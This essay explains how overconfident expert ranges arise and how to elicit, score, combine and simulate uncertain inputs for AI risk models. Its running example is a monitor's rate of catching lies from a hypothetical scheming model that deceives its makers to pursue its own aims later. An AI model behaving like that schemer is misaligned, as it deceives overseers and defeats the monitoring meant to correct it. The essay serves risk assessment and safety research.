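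McKenzie and colleagues tested whether experts set better ranges than novices. They asked information technology (IT) professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego for ranges about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on one subject and not on the other. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which alone should have made them contain it more often, but they were also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. An expert's range for a detection rate is therefore likely to be more informative than a novice's, but there is little reason to expect it to contain the truth more often.

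### Error bars in physics

Published ranges in physics have also been too narrow, despite good instruments and careful checking. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared old measurements with later, more precise values and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. For 7 percent of 306 estimates of particle properties, the later value fell outside the 98 percent range. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 measurements each, the share ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14. That median is lower than the 20 to 50 percent in the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, but still seven times the expected 2 percent.

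The usual cause is systematic error, which affects every reading from the same apparatus. If a scale reads 1 percent too high, weighing something a thousand times gives a very precise wrong answer. Transfer error affects the analyst's test in the same way. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden observed that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their values almost always differed by many times the error that either had calculated. He thought the calculated errors were essentially unrelated to the real ones.

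Because of similar disappointments, particle physicists usually accept a discovery only if the result is at least five standard deviations from what they would expect if the effect did not exist. On a bell curve, chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a million times. Physicists would not need such a strict rule if they could take the stated errors at face value.

### The reactor safety study

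In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen published WASH-1400, a study for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. It estimated the probability that a reactor core would melt. No commercial reactor core had melted, so the team estimated how likely individual parts and people were to fail, and combined those probabilities using diagrams of possible accidents. This is close to what AI risk modellers do now.

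Three years later, a seven-member group that included past critics and defenders of the study reviewed it. The group wrote in Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that it couldn't tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. It was certain that the error bands were too narrow, but added, "We cannot say by how much." The group's chairman, Harold Lewis, repeated this on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* and said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

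Lewis and colleagues could be sure that the range was too narrow without knowing the true value, because they had found sources of error that it didn't properly include. The study had little data on failures and no good way to estimate how often a single event would disable several safety systems together. It also used poor statistical methods and carried uncertainties through the calculation inconsistently. Some of the other flaws pushed the estimate up. For instance, the study didn't account for operators improvising to limit an accident.

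Critics can help in setting an uncertainty range because they are good at thinking of reasons the true value might fall outside someone else's range. According to the NRC's summary of the review, the study's staff had sometimes evaded or failed to acknowledge sound comments from critics.

The nuclear industry disputed how much Rasmussen's study had understated its uncertainty. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal Nuclear Technology, cites a report by the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, which concluded that the study's error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated". Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* also defended the study against the charge of optimism, estimating that its average risk was about 12 times too high and reactors were therefore safer than it had reported.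 But the same comparison estimated that the study's 90 percent error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues still recommended the method. They thought it had made reactor safety a more rational subject, and that it was useful even for parameters with only upper and lower bounds, as long as the results were stated properly. An AI risk model with few measured inputs could meet that condition, but not if its only result is a single figure.

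### Ranges for the future of AI

In late 2024 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, giving 90 percent ranges instead of single answers. One question was what percentage of human participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, showed that the readers were overconfident on this question before anyone knew the answer. If three people give ranges of 20 to 40, 50 to 60 and 80 to 95, at most one can be right, because the ranges don't overlap. Similarly, the readers' ranges were so narrow and so scattered that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them. The hit rate therefore can't be above 50 percent, even though any reader could have guaranteed a hit by answering 0 to 100.

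This method gives only an upper limit on the hit rate, and the real rate may be much lower. Carlini noted that OpenAI's o3 model probably already beat more than 90 percent of participants. If that result counts, every range that ended below 90 is already wrong, because a best score can't go down.

The method also applies to a group, so it doesn't identify which readers were overconfident. The readers were volunteers from one website. Carlini said that the overconfidence was consistent across all the questions, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among people who thought it was a fad. He couldn't grade the answers in early 2025, and the first questions don't come due until 2027.

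### Why ranges come out too narrow

One proposed cause is anchoring. A person starts from a best guess, moves outwards until the values begin to seem doubtful, and stops too soon. If this is right, people should give wider ranges when they consider each end separately, without starting from a best guess. An irrelevant number should also shift the whole range towards it. This may have happened to the outside expert who read Murray and colleagues' planted figure of 85 percent before giving his own.

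A second explanation is that people remember only a few cases and treat the spread of those as the spread of all cases. If someone remembers *n* cases and uses the lowest and highest as her range, the chance that a new case from the same population falls inside is

(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

because the new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1, and it misses only if it comes first or last. Suppose the analyst remembers three monitors, with detection rates of 15, 30 and 45 percent. Her range of 15 to 45 would contain the next monitor's rate half the time. She would need 19 cases to reach 90 percent. This predicts overconfidence even in people who are trying hard to be honest. It also predicts that they will do better if somebody gives them a range and asks how likely it is to contain the answer, since the share of remembered cases inside a fixed range is right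 on average, while the spread of a few cases is usually too small.

The third candidate is a preference for informative answers. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay with Matthew Mandelkern, gives the example of a dinner guest saying when he will arrive. "5:30ish" is more useful than "between 5 and 8", although the second is much more likely to be true. On this view, people know that their ranges will often miss, and they would say so if asked how confident they really were. They should also widen their ranges if misses start to have more serious consequences.

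A commenter on the essay objected that people may well use something like 50 percent ranges in daily life, but a researcher who asks for a 90 percent range is explicitly asking for a wider one. The habit could explain the error, but it doesn't make the error reasonable. An analyst who gives a narrow range because it sounds more useful is still entering the wrong range into the risk model.

*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* is evidence that a preference for informative answers can't be the whole explanation. The experiment asked people for a single estimate and varied the penalty for guessing too high or too low. Someone who isn't sure how long it takes to get to the airport should leave early, since missing the flight is worse than waiting, and the less sure she is, the earlier she should leave. The size of this adjustment shows how uncertain she thinks she is. People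 in the experiment adjusted less than they should have, given what they knew. Nobody had asked them for an informative range, so they seem to have been too sure of their estimates.

### Where people do well

Weather forecasters are the standard exception. Lichtenstein and colleagues found them quite well calibrated when they gave probabilities for events such as rain, and some data suggested that they weren't overconfident about quantities such as the next day's high temperature either. Forecasters make these judgments every day and soon learn whether they were right. Lichtenstein and colleagues couldn't say, though, whether training, experience, special instructions or the subject made the difference. People who set odds on racehorses also learn the results quickly, within minutes, and Lewis and colleagues reported that the odds at the start of a race agree remarkably well with the results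 over the long run.

AI risk modellers get feedback like this on few parameters, if any. In *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology), Fischhoff contrasts weather forecasters with the political experts Philip Tetlock studied, whose confidence he thinks readers should discount. He argues that nobody can tell which group an expert resembles unless the expert states a level of confidence and someone compares it with what happens.

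Hit rates also depend heavily on how the question is put. Mandelkern and his co-author describe an experiment that asked for 80 percent ranges in two ways. The first was a single request for a low and a high value. The second asked separately for a number people were 90 percent sure was below the truth and a number they were 90 percent sure was above it. Both methods ask for the same range, but the hit rate was 39 percent for the first and 57 percent for the second. Soll and Klayman likewise found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers and said how sure they were.

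Part of the overconfidence must come from the form of the question, because an 18-point difference would be hard to explain if a range simply reported what somebody believes. But even the better form fell 23 points short. Experts usually give AI risk models their numbers as ranges, so it makes little practical difference whether the fault is in their beliefs or in how they turn those beliefs into ranges.

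### What helps

Asking for the two ends separately is the easiest remedy. The result fits both the anchoring and the small-sample explanations, because a separate question about the upper end may also bring new cases to mind.

Another approach is to let people choose their own level of confidence. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study that asked experts for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and then asked how confident they were that the range contained the truth. The IDEA protocol, a procedure for expert elicitation, uses the same four steps. The 80 percent ranges contained the truth 68 percent of the time. On average, the experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points, with a 95 percent range from 3.5 to 20. The study called this a substantial improvement on earlier work, but the earlier work used different people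 and questions, so some of the improvement may not be due to the method.

| How the 80 percent range was obtained | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Both ends in one question | 39% |
| Each end in its own question | 57% |
| Limits and best guess first, confidence last | 68% |

In a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran introduced a method called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES. It divides all possible values into bins, and the person making the estimate gives a probability for each bin. Haran found that this reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it.

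Here is how it might work for the analyst's original guess:

| Detection rate | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 10% |
| 10 to 20% | 15% |
| 20 to 30% | 20% |
| 30 to 40% | 18% |
| 40 to 50% | 12% |
| 50 to 60% | 9% |
| 60 to 70% | 6% |
| 70 to 80% | 5% |
| 80 to 90% | 3% |
| 90 to 100% | 2% |

She gave the bins from 10 to 60 percent a total probability of 74 percent, so by her own estimates, what she called a 90 percent range is only a 74 percent range. To get a 90 percent range, she cuts 5 percent of the probability off each end. This gives a range of 5 to 80 percent, assuming that the probability is spread evenly within the lowest bin. With this method she has to consider values above 60 percent, which she might never have done if she had started from 30 percent and worked outwards.

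Practice helps too, though Lichtenstein and colleagues' review cited only a few studies in which people learned to become somewhat better calibrated.

An organiser could instead stretch everybody's ranges afterwards. If ranges are 40 percent as wide as they should be, they need to be made 2.5 times as wide. On the log-odds scale, this turns the analyst's 10 to 60 percent into 2 to 91 percent. But Alpert and Raiffa warned against simply telling people to spread out their ranges, because the error varied a great deal between questions and individuals. The 40 percent figure was also among the worst cases that Soll and Klayman found. If an analyst had already worked through her sources of error, stretching her range would correct for the same mistake twice.

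### The price of a wide range

A range that is too wide can also do harm. The better monitor from the earlier example, which catches 80 percent of false claims for an extra $150,000 a year, is worth buying if the present one catches less than 65 percent. A range of 10 to 60 percent for the present monitor was enough to justify buying the new one, but 7 to 71 percent isn't, because at 71 percent the new monitor would save only $90,000 a year. A manager who insisted on being sure would then not buy it, even though it is worth buying across almost the entire range.

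To compare ranges fairly, we need a score that counts both width and misses. Statisticians use the interval score, where lower is better:

score = width of the range + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the true value, if it falls outside)

Here α is the expected share of true values that fall outside the range, which is 0.1 for a 90 percent range. Each point between the true value and the nearest end of the range then adds 20 to the score. If the true detection rate is 73 percent, a range of 20 to 40 has a width of 20 and misses by 33 points, so its score is 20 + 20 × 33 = 680. A range of 5 to 95 includes the true rate, so its score is just its width, 90.

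| Range | Score if the true rate is 30% | Score if the true rate is 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40% | 20 | 680 |
| 10 to 60% | 50 | 310 |
| 7 to 71% | 64 | 104 |
| 5 to 95% | 90 | 90 |
| 0 to 100% | 100 | 100 |

The multiplier of 20 gives an analyst a reason to report her range honestly. Raising the upper end by one point always adds 1 to the score, but it also subtracts 20 if the truth lies beyond the new end. Raising it therefore lowers her expected score as long as she thinks the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. She gets the best expected score by stopping where she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the truth is higher. The same argument applies to the lower end, so her best choice is a 90 percent range with a 5 percent chance on each side.

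Narrow ranges can still score better than wide ones if they usually contain the true value. If someone always gave a range 20 points wide, and all her misses were as bad as the one above, she would do better than someone who always answered 5 to 95 and was always right, provided that she missed less than about 11 percent of the time. At the 50 percent hit rate that McKenzie and colleagues describe, she would do worse, with an average score of 350.

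The score treats every percentage point alike, which doesn't always suit a risk model. A single point matters much more for a very good monitor, so it makes more sense to calculate that score from the logarithm of the odds. For costs that could span several orders of magnitude, using the logarithm of the cost keeps one expensive break-in from outweighing all the other scores. Either way, nobody can calculate the score until the true value is known.

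## Testing a range when the true value cannot be observed

Interval scores and hit rates can't be calculated without knowing the true value of the quantity being estimated. For example, an expert might give a 90 percent range of 5 to 40 percent for the share of lies that a monitor would catch from a highly capable scheming model, one that deceives its makers so that it can pursue its own aims later. Checking this range would require a representative sample of the model's lies, including those nobody has recognised, and researchers may never have one.

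### What "overconfident" can mean for one range

Even if someone learned that the true rate was 2 percent, which is outside the expert's range, one miss wouldn't prove her overconfident. We would need to check many of her answers to show that, and she has given only one, which nobody can check.

Calling an expert's range overconfident can still mean something when nobody can observe the true value. It may mean that her ranges on similar questions miss more often than she expects, which other people can test on questions with known answers. It may be a claim about her reasoning. Lewis and colleagues, for example, didn't know the true probability of a core melt, but they knew of errors that the reactor study's range had left out. Or it may mean that her range contradicts something else she believes, which people can discover by asking her more questions.

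### Seed questions

*Expert Elicitation* points out that people turn to experts when they have no data, which makes it hard to measure how accurate the experts are. The organisers can still test the experts with seed questions, which are about other quantities in the same field whose values the organisers know or will soon know.

Suppose the expert gives 90 percent ranges for ten seed questions. If she is calibrated and her hits are independent, the chance that six or fewer of her ranges contain the true value is

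P(6 or fewer) = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 0 to 6

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* ranges hit. This comes to about 1.3 percent, so a score of six is good evidence that her ranges are too narrow. A score of seven or more is much weaker evidence that they are wide enough. Someone whose ranges really hit only 70 percent of the time would score at least seven about 65 percent of the time, and someone with a hit rate of 50 percent would still do so 17 percent of the time. With 30 seeds and a pass mark of 24, the person with the 70 percent hit rate would pass only 16 percent of the time, and a calibrated expert would fail less than 3 percent of the time. But 30 good seed questions are hard to find.

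The best-known procedure built on seeds is the classical model, which Roger Cooke introduced in the late 1980s and which advisers used during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It gives the experts who do best on the seeds more weight in the final answer. For every question, each expert states a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that she thinks the truth has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. These three values divide the possible answers into four slots. Over many questions, a calibrated expert should find 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values in the four slots.

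The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a calibrated expert would fit those shares at least as badly as this one did. To calculate it, the analyst works out

2*n* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

where *n* is the number of seeds, *sᵢ* is the share of true values that fell in slot *i*, and *pᵢ* is the share that should have, and then looks up the result in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. With ten seeds, the scores might look like this:

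| True values in the four slots, from lowest to highest | Ranges that hit | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 9 of 10 | 0.68 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 0, 3, 3, 4 | 6 of 10 | 0.008 |

The last two experts have the same hit rate, but the third scores much lower because she missed in the same direction every time. The second expert's 0.10 is well above the 1.3 percent from counting hits alone, partly because her answers split evenly around her medians and partly because the chi-squared table is only a rough approximation for ten questions.

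An expert could get a high calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also uses an information score, which measures how concentrated her answers are compared with an even spread over all the plausible values. Her weight is the product of the two scores. If the first expert in the table doubled her information score by narrowing her ranges, but her calibration score dropped to 0.10 as a result, she would keep less than a third of her weight.

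The analyst then applies the weights to the experts' probabilities for the target question. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) warns against averaging the ends of the ranges instead. If one expert says 5 to 15 percent and another says 75 to 85, averaging the ends gives 40 to 50 percent. This range is just as narrow, and both experts consider it very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities gives a wide range that allows for either to be right.

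### Does the weighting work?

Cooke and his co-authors collected 49 studies, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions about their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, low enough that a statistician would reject the hypothesis that they were calibrated.

A fair test of the weights needs questions that weren't used to set them. Colson and Cooke explain in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that researchers rarely learn the answers to the target questions, so they hold back some of the seed questions for the test. Cooke and colleagues set the weights from 80 percent of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the rest. The weighted panel had a higher combined score than a panel with equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by luck about twice in ten million tries.

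The gain came from narrower ranges, however. On the held-back seeds, the weighted panels had an average calibration score of 0.43 and the equally weighted panels had 0.54, where a perfectly calibrated panel would average 0.5. Equal weighting, with probabilities averaged properly, did at least as well on calibration, so someone mainly worried that a panel's range is too narrow has little reason to prefer the weights.

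Critics have asked whether differences in experts' scores reflect skill, since an expert might have been tired that day or lucky with the questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers. For each study they created 1,000 imaginary panels, in which each "expert" had a random mix of the real experts' answers. If the differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should have been among the top 5 percent of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20 of them. Some experts are better calibrated than others, although Cooke and colleagues think noise might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

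Identifying the good experts is harder. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers recalculated the experts' weights using every possible set of 13 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues concede that their results support the method but not any particular set of weights.

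### Passing on seeds and failing on the target

Touzet and colleagues recommend elicitation with calibration for AI risk. For the scheming model, good seeds might be detection rates from experiments that a laboratory has finished but not published. Such experiments would probably be the closest match available, but they all involve lies that the researchers already knew about, because nobody has reliable labels for other lies.

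An expert could be perfectly calibrated on these seeds and still set a bad range for the target. Suppose her 90 percent range on the seeds extends a factor of 3 either side of her estimate, and the true odds of detection fall inside it nine times in ten. The scheming model adds another source of error, because it may lie in ways that no test model has. If that error is within a factor of 10 nine times in ten, and is independent of the first, her 90 percent range for the target should extend a factor of about 13 either side. If she keeps using a factor of 3, her range has only a 52 percent chance of containing the true odds.

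An expert would presumably widen her range for a less familiar question, but the seed questions can't show whether she widens it enough unless some of them are just as unfamiliar. Weighting the experts doesn't help either if they all share a false assumption, such as that a capable model's internal activity always looks different when it lies. Every expert's range, including the best one's, would then be off in the same direction.

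Seeds are still useful. An expert whose ranges contain the true value for four out of ten seeds, on detection rates like those in published studies, is unlikely to do better on a scheming model. A bad seed score is therefore a good reason to distrust the expert's range, though a good score removes only that one reason. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane) calls the method fairly demanding, and the ice sheet researchers took longer to agree on their seeds than to produce them.

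### Short-term questions tied to the long-term one

Another substitute is to find an event that will happen soon and whose outcome would change the long-term estimate. Suppose an outside team plans to build a new deceptive test model next year, and the monitor fails the test if it doesn't catch most of the model's lies. The expert thinks there is a 50 percent chance that monitors would catch fewer than one in ten of a real schemer's lies. If they would catch that few, she thinks the monitor has an 80 percent chance of failing next year's test, and otherwise a 50 percent chance.

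Her answers imply a 65 percent chance that the monitor fails, which the organisers can score along with her other forecasts. By Bayes' rule, they also imply that a failure should raise her 50 percent estimate to 62 percent and a success should lower it to 29 percent. If she sees the monitor fail and keeps her estimate at 50 percent, one of her numbers is wrong.

However, the link between the test and the real schemer depends on the 80 and the 50, which are guesses that next year's result can't check. A closer link would make the test more informative, but *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) calls proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive". The 2022 tournament on existential risk illustrates the difficulty. The organisers hoped to learn whether accuracy on near-term questions was related to people's long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy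 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the domain experts did about equally well overall on the questions with known answers. Their equal accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's probability of extinction through AI, although the two probabilities were far apart.

### Predicting other people's answers

Forecasters put in more effort when somebody will score them, but nobody can score them against a true value that is never observed. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose scoring forecasters against each other instead. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and get near the truth, her best strategy is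 to do the same.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on a careless answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by being the only one to change their answer. If everyone knows that Anna always does the modelling, the first two answers can no longer win the prize. The method therefore depends on some forecasters always doing the modelling and on the others knowing that they do.

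In a randomised experiment, 1,284 people answered ten questions about the near future, such as oil prices and covid cases. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, a second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. The median scores for their best guesses were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better, so trying to match the panel worked about as well as trying to match reality. Trying to match the panel did slightly worse (−0.51 against −0.61) when the researchers scored all the percentiles people gave, including the ends of their ranges, which are the part that needs testing here.

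The same paper includes a trial on questions that nobody can settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many American covid deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for their median estimates, though it fell to 0.60 for the 25th percentiles. They also forecast total deaths, which can be counted. For 2021, their median was about 110,000 and their 95th percentile was 300,000. By the end of September, there had already been nearly 317,000.

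The miss shows that close agreement between the teams didn't guarantee accuracy. Both had read the same epidemiological models and news stories, and reciprocal scoring doesn't penalize a mistake that both teams make. But one miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were overconfident, any more than it would for the expert on scheming models.

It can also discourage people from using what they know. Seven of the 19 forecasters who answered a later survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. Karger and colleagues argue that private information is a small problem in large teams: if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent. This argument holds for an obscure article but not for an AI company's confidential test results, which an outsider has almost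 no chance of finding. An employee who had seen those results would score better by ignoring them.

### Checking answers against each other

Some errors show up without any outside information. In the experiment on reciprocal scoring, the researchers excluded 72 people whose percentiles were out of order on at least two questions. An example would be someone who gives a 5 percent chance of fewer than 700 cases and a 25 percent chance of fewer than 500, which can't both be right because any count below 500 is also below 700.

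Asking complementary questions is a more demanding check. Suppose the expert says there is a 30 percent chance that the monitor catches at least half of a schemer's lies. A week later, somebody asks how likely it is to catch fewer than half, and she says 85 percent. The two answers should add up to 100 percent, but they add up to 115. If she treated them as fair prices, she would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the monitor catches at least half, and 85 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it catches fewer. Only one ticket could win, so she would lose 15 cents either way.

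Asking about the complement can test a range too. She gave 5 to 40 percent for the share of lies caught. If she later gives 40 to 85 percent for the share missed, that implies 15 to 60 percent caught. Only one of these can be her 90 percent range, and the change in wording alone would have moved the ends by 10 and 20 points. Her uncertainty should be at least as large as this discrepancy. A cautious organiser would show her both answers and ask her to reconsider, starting from the wider span of 5 to 60 percent.

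Rewording a question can also reveal that it was ambiguous. An expert could consistently answer 10 percent to "What share of the model's lies would the monitor catch?" and 90 percent to "How likely is the monitor to catch the model lying?" if she took the second question to mean catching at least one lie.

A person can easily make her answers consistent, though, by calculating the second probability from the first so that they add up to 100 percent. The organisers should therefore leave some time between the questions or mix them in with others. She can also be consistent and completely wrong. If she gives a 0.1 percent chance that the monitor fails and a 99.9 percent chance that it doesn't, she passes the consistency check, and so does someone who gives the same numbers reversed.

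### Belief and plausibility

If none of these tests can establish that a range can be trusted, the expert could report her ignorance separately instead of combining it into one probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) explains one way to do this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. What is the chance of rolling a star?

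You have seen three of the die's six sides, and one of them has a star. One side in six certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. Two sides certainly don't have one, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. A reasonable probability is 1/3, the share of the seen sides that have a star. Belief and plausibility differ because three sides are unseen. If you looked at those too, belief, plausibility and probability would all become the same number.

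To apply this to a risk, an expert divides a total of 1 between the evidence that the event will happen (C), the evidence that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn uses these to show that a 25 percent risk of extinction from AI can mean very different things. An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance thinks she knows the odds, and the plausibility of extinction is also 0.25. Another expert might have C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. Her probability is also 25 percent, but she has almost no evidence either way, and the plausibility is 0.997. The difference matters to a government that wants to know whether more research would help.

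An expert who sounds sceptical and one who sounds alarmed may also disagree less than they appear to. With suitable values of N and I, one can have a probability of 0.1 percent and the other 25 percent even though both have a belief of 0.0005. They would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it.

But the formula for probability ignores I, which amounts to assuming that the unknown sides of the die have stars in the same proportion as the known ones. Someone who split the ignorance evenly between star and no star would get 5/12 for the die instead of 1/3, and almost exactly 50 percent for the second expert instead of 25. When there is that much ignorance, the probability depends mostly on how the analyst divides it.

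For the monitor, an organiser would ask an expert how strong the evidence is that it would catch at least half of a schemer's lies, and how strong the evidence is that it wouldn't. If the expert answers 0.1 and 0.2, her belief is 0.1 and her plausibility is 0.8. The gap between belief and plausibility shows how little is known, which a single estimate of 33 percent would hide. But these numbers are guesses too, and Lohn admits that they may be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had more practice estimating probabilities.

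Ranges of belief and plausibility are also harder to prove wrong. If an expert gives a belief of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.8 on each of a hundred questions, anywhere from 10 to 80 of the events could happen without contradicting her. Cooke and colleagues disagree with Lohn and think an analyst should be able to explain why uncertainty is expressed as subjective probability rather than as imprecision or degrees of possibility. Their method relies on experts stating probabilities that can be checked against seed questions.

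### Experts who disagree

Belief and plausibility are harder to use when an analyst must combine several experts' judgments. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident in a catastrophe. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85 and 80 percent mean and on which rule the analyst uses. Dempster's rule discards the combinations in which the experts contradict each other and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance.

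| Meaning of the remaining 85 and 80 percent | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The same two statements therefore support a belief of 3 percent or 32 percent. Under Dempster's rule, two people who each put the risk at 15 percent or more have a combined estimate of about 4 percent, because the rule treats their doubts as separate evidence against catastrophe. This would be right if they had studied different things. But AI experts have mostly read the same papers, and for them Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is similar to an average. If neither person assigns any probability to ignorance, pooling gives about 17 percent.

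Dempster's rule can also give badly wrong results when the conflict is severe. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99 percent sure of concussion. Each gives the remaining 1 percent to a brain tumour. The rule discards everything they disagree on, so the combined result is certainty that the patient has a tumour. Lohn calls the variety of rules and results an important shortcoming, and argues that people who discuss AI risk should at least look at how they handle conflict. A panel could avoid choosing a rule by publishing each expert's three numbers.

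### Bands and sets of probabilities

A simpler way to avoid false precision is to report only the order of magnitude. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), uses order-of-magnitude bands. In the simplest version, an expert says whether a probability lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar approach in the UK's National Risk Register, which plots likelihood categories against impact categories to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

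Bands suit people who can tell 1 percent from 0.01 percent but not from 2 percent. They also keep a panel from arguing over differences that don't matter. The edges are awkward, since 9 and 11 percent fall into different bands while 11 and 90 percent fall into the same one. For a detector, the band should be for the miss rate, since the risk model multiplies by that rate. A band is still a range, so an expert can be overconfident about it. If she is 90 percent sure she has picked the right band, somebody has to test that confidence on seeds as well.

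An analyst can also state a set of probabilities without choosing between them. The unseen sides of Lohn's die might have no stars, or one, two or three, so the probability of rolling a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. The lowest of these is the belief and the highest is the plausibility, though Lohn warns that this doesn't always hold once an analyst has combined the views of experts who disagree. For a quantity such as a detection rate, each member of the set is a whole distribution, and a probability box consists of a lower and an upper curve that enclose them all.

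A set of probabilities shows which conclusions hold whatever the unknown sides turn out to be. But if an expert tries to be completely open-minded by including every probability from 0 to 1, new evidence never narrows the set. Bayes' rule leaves a probability of 0 at 0 and a probability of 1 at 1, and other probabilities in the set remain arbitrarily close to each. To learn anything, the expert has to rule out some probabilities before she sees the evidence.

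### Choosing without a single number

This may frustrate people who have to make a decision. The company choosing between two monitors could not decide because its range of 7 to 71 percent for the current one put the expected annual cost of keeping it between $290,000 and $930,000, compared with $350,000 for the new one, including its price. Neither monitor was cheaper for every value in the range, so a rule that requires this gives no answer.

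Other rules do give an answer, but not the same one. A manager who wants to limit the worst-case loss compares $350,000 from buying with $930,000 from not buying, and buys. One who wants to limit regret also buys, because buying could be a mistake of at most $60,000, while not buying could be a mistake of $580,000. A manager who looks only at the best case compares $350,000 with $290,000 and keeps the old monitor. A single probability distribution would have settled the choice by giving an expected loss for each option, but only by including a guess about where in the range the rate was likely to be. Without that guess, the managers have to argue about how cautious to be, which an expert on lie detection can't settle.

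## Combining uncertain numbers into a risk estimate

If the analyst is willing to say that detection rates near 30 percent are more likely than those near the ends of her 7 to 71 percent range, she can calculate an expected loss for each monitor. She can also include the other uncertain numbers in the company's model, usually with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each parameter from its range and records the spread of the results.

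### How a simulation works

The analyst starts by choosing a probability distribution for each parameter, which describes how likely each value is. She gives the detection rate a bell curve on the log-odds scale, centred on 30 percent, with 90 percent of the probability between 7 and 71 percent. She uses a range of 30 to 70 percent for the human reviewer's miss rate, and 3 to 22 percent for the chance that a false claim leads to a break-in after passing both checks. For now, she keeps the number of false claims at 20 a year and the cost of a break-in at $1 million.

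The computer then draws one value for each uncertain parameter, puts them into the formula and stores the result. Four draws might look like this:

| Detection rate | Reviewer's miss rate | Chance of a break-in | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 61% | 4% | $381,000 |
| 48% | 44% | 19% | $869,000 |
| 9% | 52% | 12% | $1,136,000 |
| 65% | 35% | 7% | $172,000 |

After 10,000 draws, she sorts the results. The 500th from the bottom and the 500th from the top mark the ends of the 90 percent range, and the average of all 10,000 is the expected loss. The share of results above $1 million is the probability that the expected loss exceeds $1 million.

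Each result is a long-run average for a company with those parameters, so the spread doesn't include luck. Even if the central values are right and break-ins average 0.7 a year, about half of years will have none. To include luck, the analyst would have to add an inner loop that simulates which claims the monitor catches and which of the others lead to break-ins. Murray and colleagues use only the outer loop and list the inner one as a possible extension.

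Taking more draws reduces the random error in the estimate but doesn't improve the evidence behind it. If 5 percent of 10,000 draws exceed some loss, the random error in that figure is about 0.4 percentage points either way. A million draws would cut the error to about 0.04 points, but the range of 7 to 71 percent would still be the analyst's judgment.

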